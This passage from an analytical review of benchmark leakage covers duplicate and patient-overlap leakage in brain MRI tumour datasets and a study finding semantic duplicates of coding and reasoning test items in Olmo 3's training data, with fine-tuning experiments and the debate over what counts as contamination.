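This calculation assumes that the copied images were as hard as the others. They seem to have been harder, since the simple network's scores imply that it got roughly 51% of the copies right and 62% of the rest. A stronger network might have offset that difficulty by memorising the copies.

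To separate them, the team tested a biomedical model and a general-purpose one. Neither had trained on the collection, so neither could have memorised it. The biomedical model scored 3.5 points higher on the copies than on the other images, and the general-purpose one 10.1 points lower. The team acknowledges that the comparison failed.

They also checked which parts of each image influenced the predictions. The share of influence from outside the brain was 29.1% for copied images and 28.1% for the others. They take the similar shares as evidence against memorisation, but this evidence is weak because a network could recognise a familiar scan from the brain itself.

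A better test would have been to retrain the networks without the copied images, as Weck and Serra did with sound recordings. On the available evidence, the copies probably did little harm to these networks, which were trained for only 12 passes through the data, using randomly altered versions of each image.

The benchmark still leaks after deduplication. The 1,140 remaining test images include slices from patients in the training set, and they come from the same sources as the training images. Comparing results before and after deduplication can't reveal this leakage, because it affects both tests.

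### How much shared patients and sources matter

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the leakage from patient overlap in the original Figshare release. They found no exact copies and little sign of near-copies between patients, so deduplication would not have removed this leakage. They trained four networks with each patient's slices on one side of the split, and again with slices assigned at random. Fold sizes and the mix of tumours were the same both times.

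The random split raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, rose from 93.9% to 98.2%. These gains are much smaller than the gains of 27 to 47 points in the Alzheimer's and Parkinson's experiments, probably because the networks already did well on new patients.

Each Figshare patient has only one type of tumour, so a network that recognises the patient can infer the label. To test whether this raises accuracy, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and changed some of the training slices. One training set included other slices from the test patients, and the other replaced these with slices of the same tumour types from other people. Including the test patients raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.9 points in one fold and 0.2 in the other, and DenseNet-121's by 4.5 and 1.9. Only the 5.9-point gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple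 tests. The experiment can't distinguish whether the networks recognised the anatomy, the tumour's position or the scanner, any of which may have contributed.

Asare removed copies and images from known shared patients from the Kaggle test set, which left 773 of the 1,600 images. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points for all six networks, to between 90.3% and 91.7%. Scores were stable in the October audit, but the two results may not conflict, because Asare used a looser definition of a copy and also removed images for sharing a patient.

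The removal may also have changed the mix of sources. EfficientNetV2-M, the most accurate of the six models, correctly classified about 99% of the images from Figshare or an unknown source, 92% from Br35H and 85% from SARTAJ. If all the removed images came from the two easier groups, the change in mix alone would lower its accuracy from 95.6% to about 91.7%, close to the actual figure of 91.3%. The fall could therefore be due to leakage, to a larger share of images from harder sources, or to both.

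Asare's figures also suggest that the networks may rely on an image's source. EfficientNetV2-M recognised all 400 test images without a tumour, most of which come from Br35H. But it classified only 58 of the 96 tumour images from Br35H correctly (60%), compared with 304 of the 305 from Figshare. One would expect this if the network had partly learned to associate Br35H with healthy brains. However, at least 15 of its 38 errors on Br35H tumours confused one tumour type with another, which that association can't explain. Some labels may be wrong, and Asare assigned sources by hash alone, so some of those may be wrong too.

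### Searching Olmo 3's training data for equivalent problems

In text, a semantic duplicate can survive deduplication because its wording differs from the test item's. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

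This definition covers much more than paraphrases. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. The matching problem in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same algorithm solves both.

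The search had four steps:

1. The researchers computed embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of text. This included 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, and it took two days on eight H100 chips.
2. For each test item, a program found the 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets with the most similar embeddings. It took either the 100 closest or a random 100 of these.
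3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each pair was a semantic duplicate.
4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that the first judge had accepted.

They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered identical or equivalent. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, the judge missed 30.4% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

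Spiesberger and colleagues describe their totals as lower bounds because of the missed duplicates and the small sample of pretraining data. But false matches raise the totals. The judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, so it would accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates as a duplicate 99% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The second judge should have removed many of these errors.

A better reason to believe the MBPP result is that about 90% of the problems had a duplicate even when the researchers considered only the closest match in each dataset. With five candidates, false matches alone would produce a rate of at most about 21%. For CodeForces, the closest matches gave a rate of 28.4%, so its total depends much more on searching beyond them.

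Of the confirmed duplicates of test questions, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP had a different problem statement but the same algorithm. Only 10% and 19%, respectively, were paraphrases in the same language.

Standard decontamination looks for matching text, so it removed few of these pairs. The most effective single method, which looks for a shared string of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already removed n-gram matches, so most of the remaining duplicates were ones that such methods miss.

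The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in the dataset for reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. Decontamination should have removed the copies, and the developers have since fixed the error.

Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that final stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely cause. But the score had risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies, so ordinary improvement may explain some of the later gain.

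### Training on half of a benchmark

To see how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. They tested it on that half (the "seen" items), the other half (the "unseen" items) and, as a control, a related benchmark. They trained some models on exact copies and others on new versions of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the training problems. For comparison, they also trained some models on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates.

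One of the benchmarks was MuSR, whose murder mysteries require several steps of reasoning. Its semantic duplicates were new stories with the same underlying logic. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The scores before fine-tuning are for both halves combined.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen | Unseen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
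| MuSR | New stories with the same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
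| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both seen and unseen items, so the models hadn't just memorised answers. Part of the gain came from the quality of the solutions they learned from. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead of Claude, accuracy rose only to about 82%.

The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test set, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were in its training data. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the seen items, while semantic duplicates helped on both seen and unseen items.

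A second experiment tried to match the rate of duplication in real training data. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, which suggests four duplicates per 10,000 texts. The researchers therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items, and trained one Olmo model and two Qwen models on the resulting data. After ten passes through the data, their accuracy on the unseen mysteries was 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than that of models trained only on ordinary examples.

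The dose of duplicates was probably less realistic than intended. The rate came from simple Python tasks, which are common on the web, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Each mystery had only four duplicates, but murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. For Olmo, the duplicates gave no advantage on unseen items after five passes. Part of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse.

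### Leakage or legitimate practice

People disagree about whether training on similar problems is leakage. Spiesberger and colleagues object to treating the resulting gains as evidence of general reasoning. They use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes contamination with test items from "task contamination", in which the training data contains examples of the same task. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one more or less by rote.

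*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) accepts that minor variations on a training question may count as contamination. But it points out that prior exposure also greatly improves people's results in cognitive tests, which complicates any rule about how new a test question must be.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection that developers may want to include every common task in the training data, because someone who needs a function to filter a list doesn't care how many similar functions the model has seen. But they reply that developers should then disclose that the test isn't independent of the training data.

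These duplicates can arise even if nobody copied a test. *Soft contamination*, an earlier version of the Olmo 3 study, notes that people can independently invent similar problems. Many programmers who have never heard of MBPP must have written a function that keeps the even numbers in a list.

The results on unseen items suggest that the models learned a method. By contrast, when Schaeffer and colleagues studied exact copies of MATH problems, accuracy collapsed once they reworded the problems.

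The control results are much weaker evidence that the learning was narrow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's control benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show improvement. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. MBPP's control, HumanEval, is a better match because it also consists of short programming tasks. Training on MBPP duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. The earlier version of the study suggests that the duplicates were varied enough to require some generalisation. The gain on MBPP therefore looks like ordinary learning.

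Whether these duplicates count as leakage depends on what the developer claims. Similar functions in the training data are legitimate if the claim is that a model can write common functions, because users will ask for those too, but they make the score misleading if the claim is that it can solve unfamiliar problems. Training on similar material also makes models harder to compare, since a model trained on more murder mysteries may score higher on MuSR without being better at other reasoning. A translated exam question with its answer is a clearer case of leakage, because the model could answer correctly from memory.

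### What each remaining leak requires

To prevent patient leakage, researchers need to keep patient IDs from collection onwards and use them to split the data by patient. Researchers can recover only some of the IDs later. Vangala and colleagues traced 12.6% of the Kaggle test images to a patient, and Asare traced 19% with looser matching.

A control classifier based on file properties can detect a source confound in minutes but doesn't remove it. Holding out whole sources wouldn't work for the Kaggle collection, because Br35H supplied nearly all the images without a tumour. The best solution is to collect images with and without tumours from every source. Otherwise, researchers can test within one source, where the source can't reveal the label. The Kaggle test set would allow a small test of this kind, since it has 96 Br35H images with a tumour and 391 without.

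Finding semantic duplicates requires a search by meaning, which outsiders can do only if the training data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a small, open model to judge pairs, and they trained two such models as a first step. The CodeForces model found 84% of the duplicates in its validation set and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other pairs. If only one pair in 1,000 were a duplicate, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong, so an embedding search would have to narrow down the candidates first.

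Deleting everything the search finds could make the model worse for programmers, who need it to know common algorithms. Developers can instead report how many duplicates they found. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a related control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

When the training data is secret, outsiders can only look for indirect signs of leakage. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models answer 100 questions from deliberately damaged rewrites. Some models did better with several rewrites than with a faithful version, which the researchers interpret as a sign of contamination. But several rewrites might also help for other reasons, such as giving the model more than one attempt at interpreting the question.

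Questions written after developers gathered the training data can't have been copied into it, but they may closely resemble older problems. In *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, Leech reports that at least three of 15 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had close variants online when the exam took place. To avoid such overlap, test makers would have to search older material for similar problems before adopting a question.
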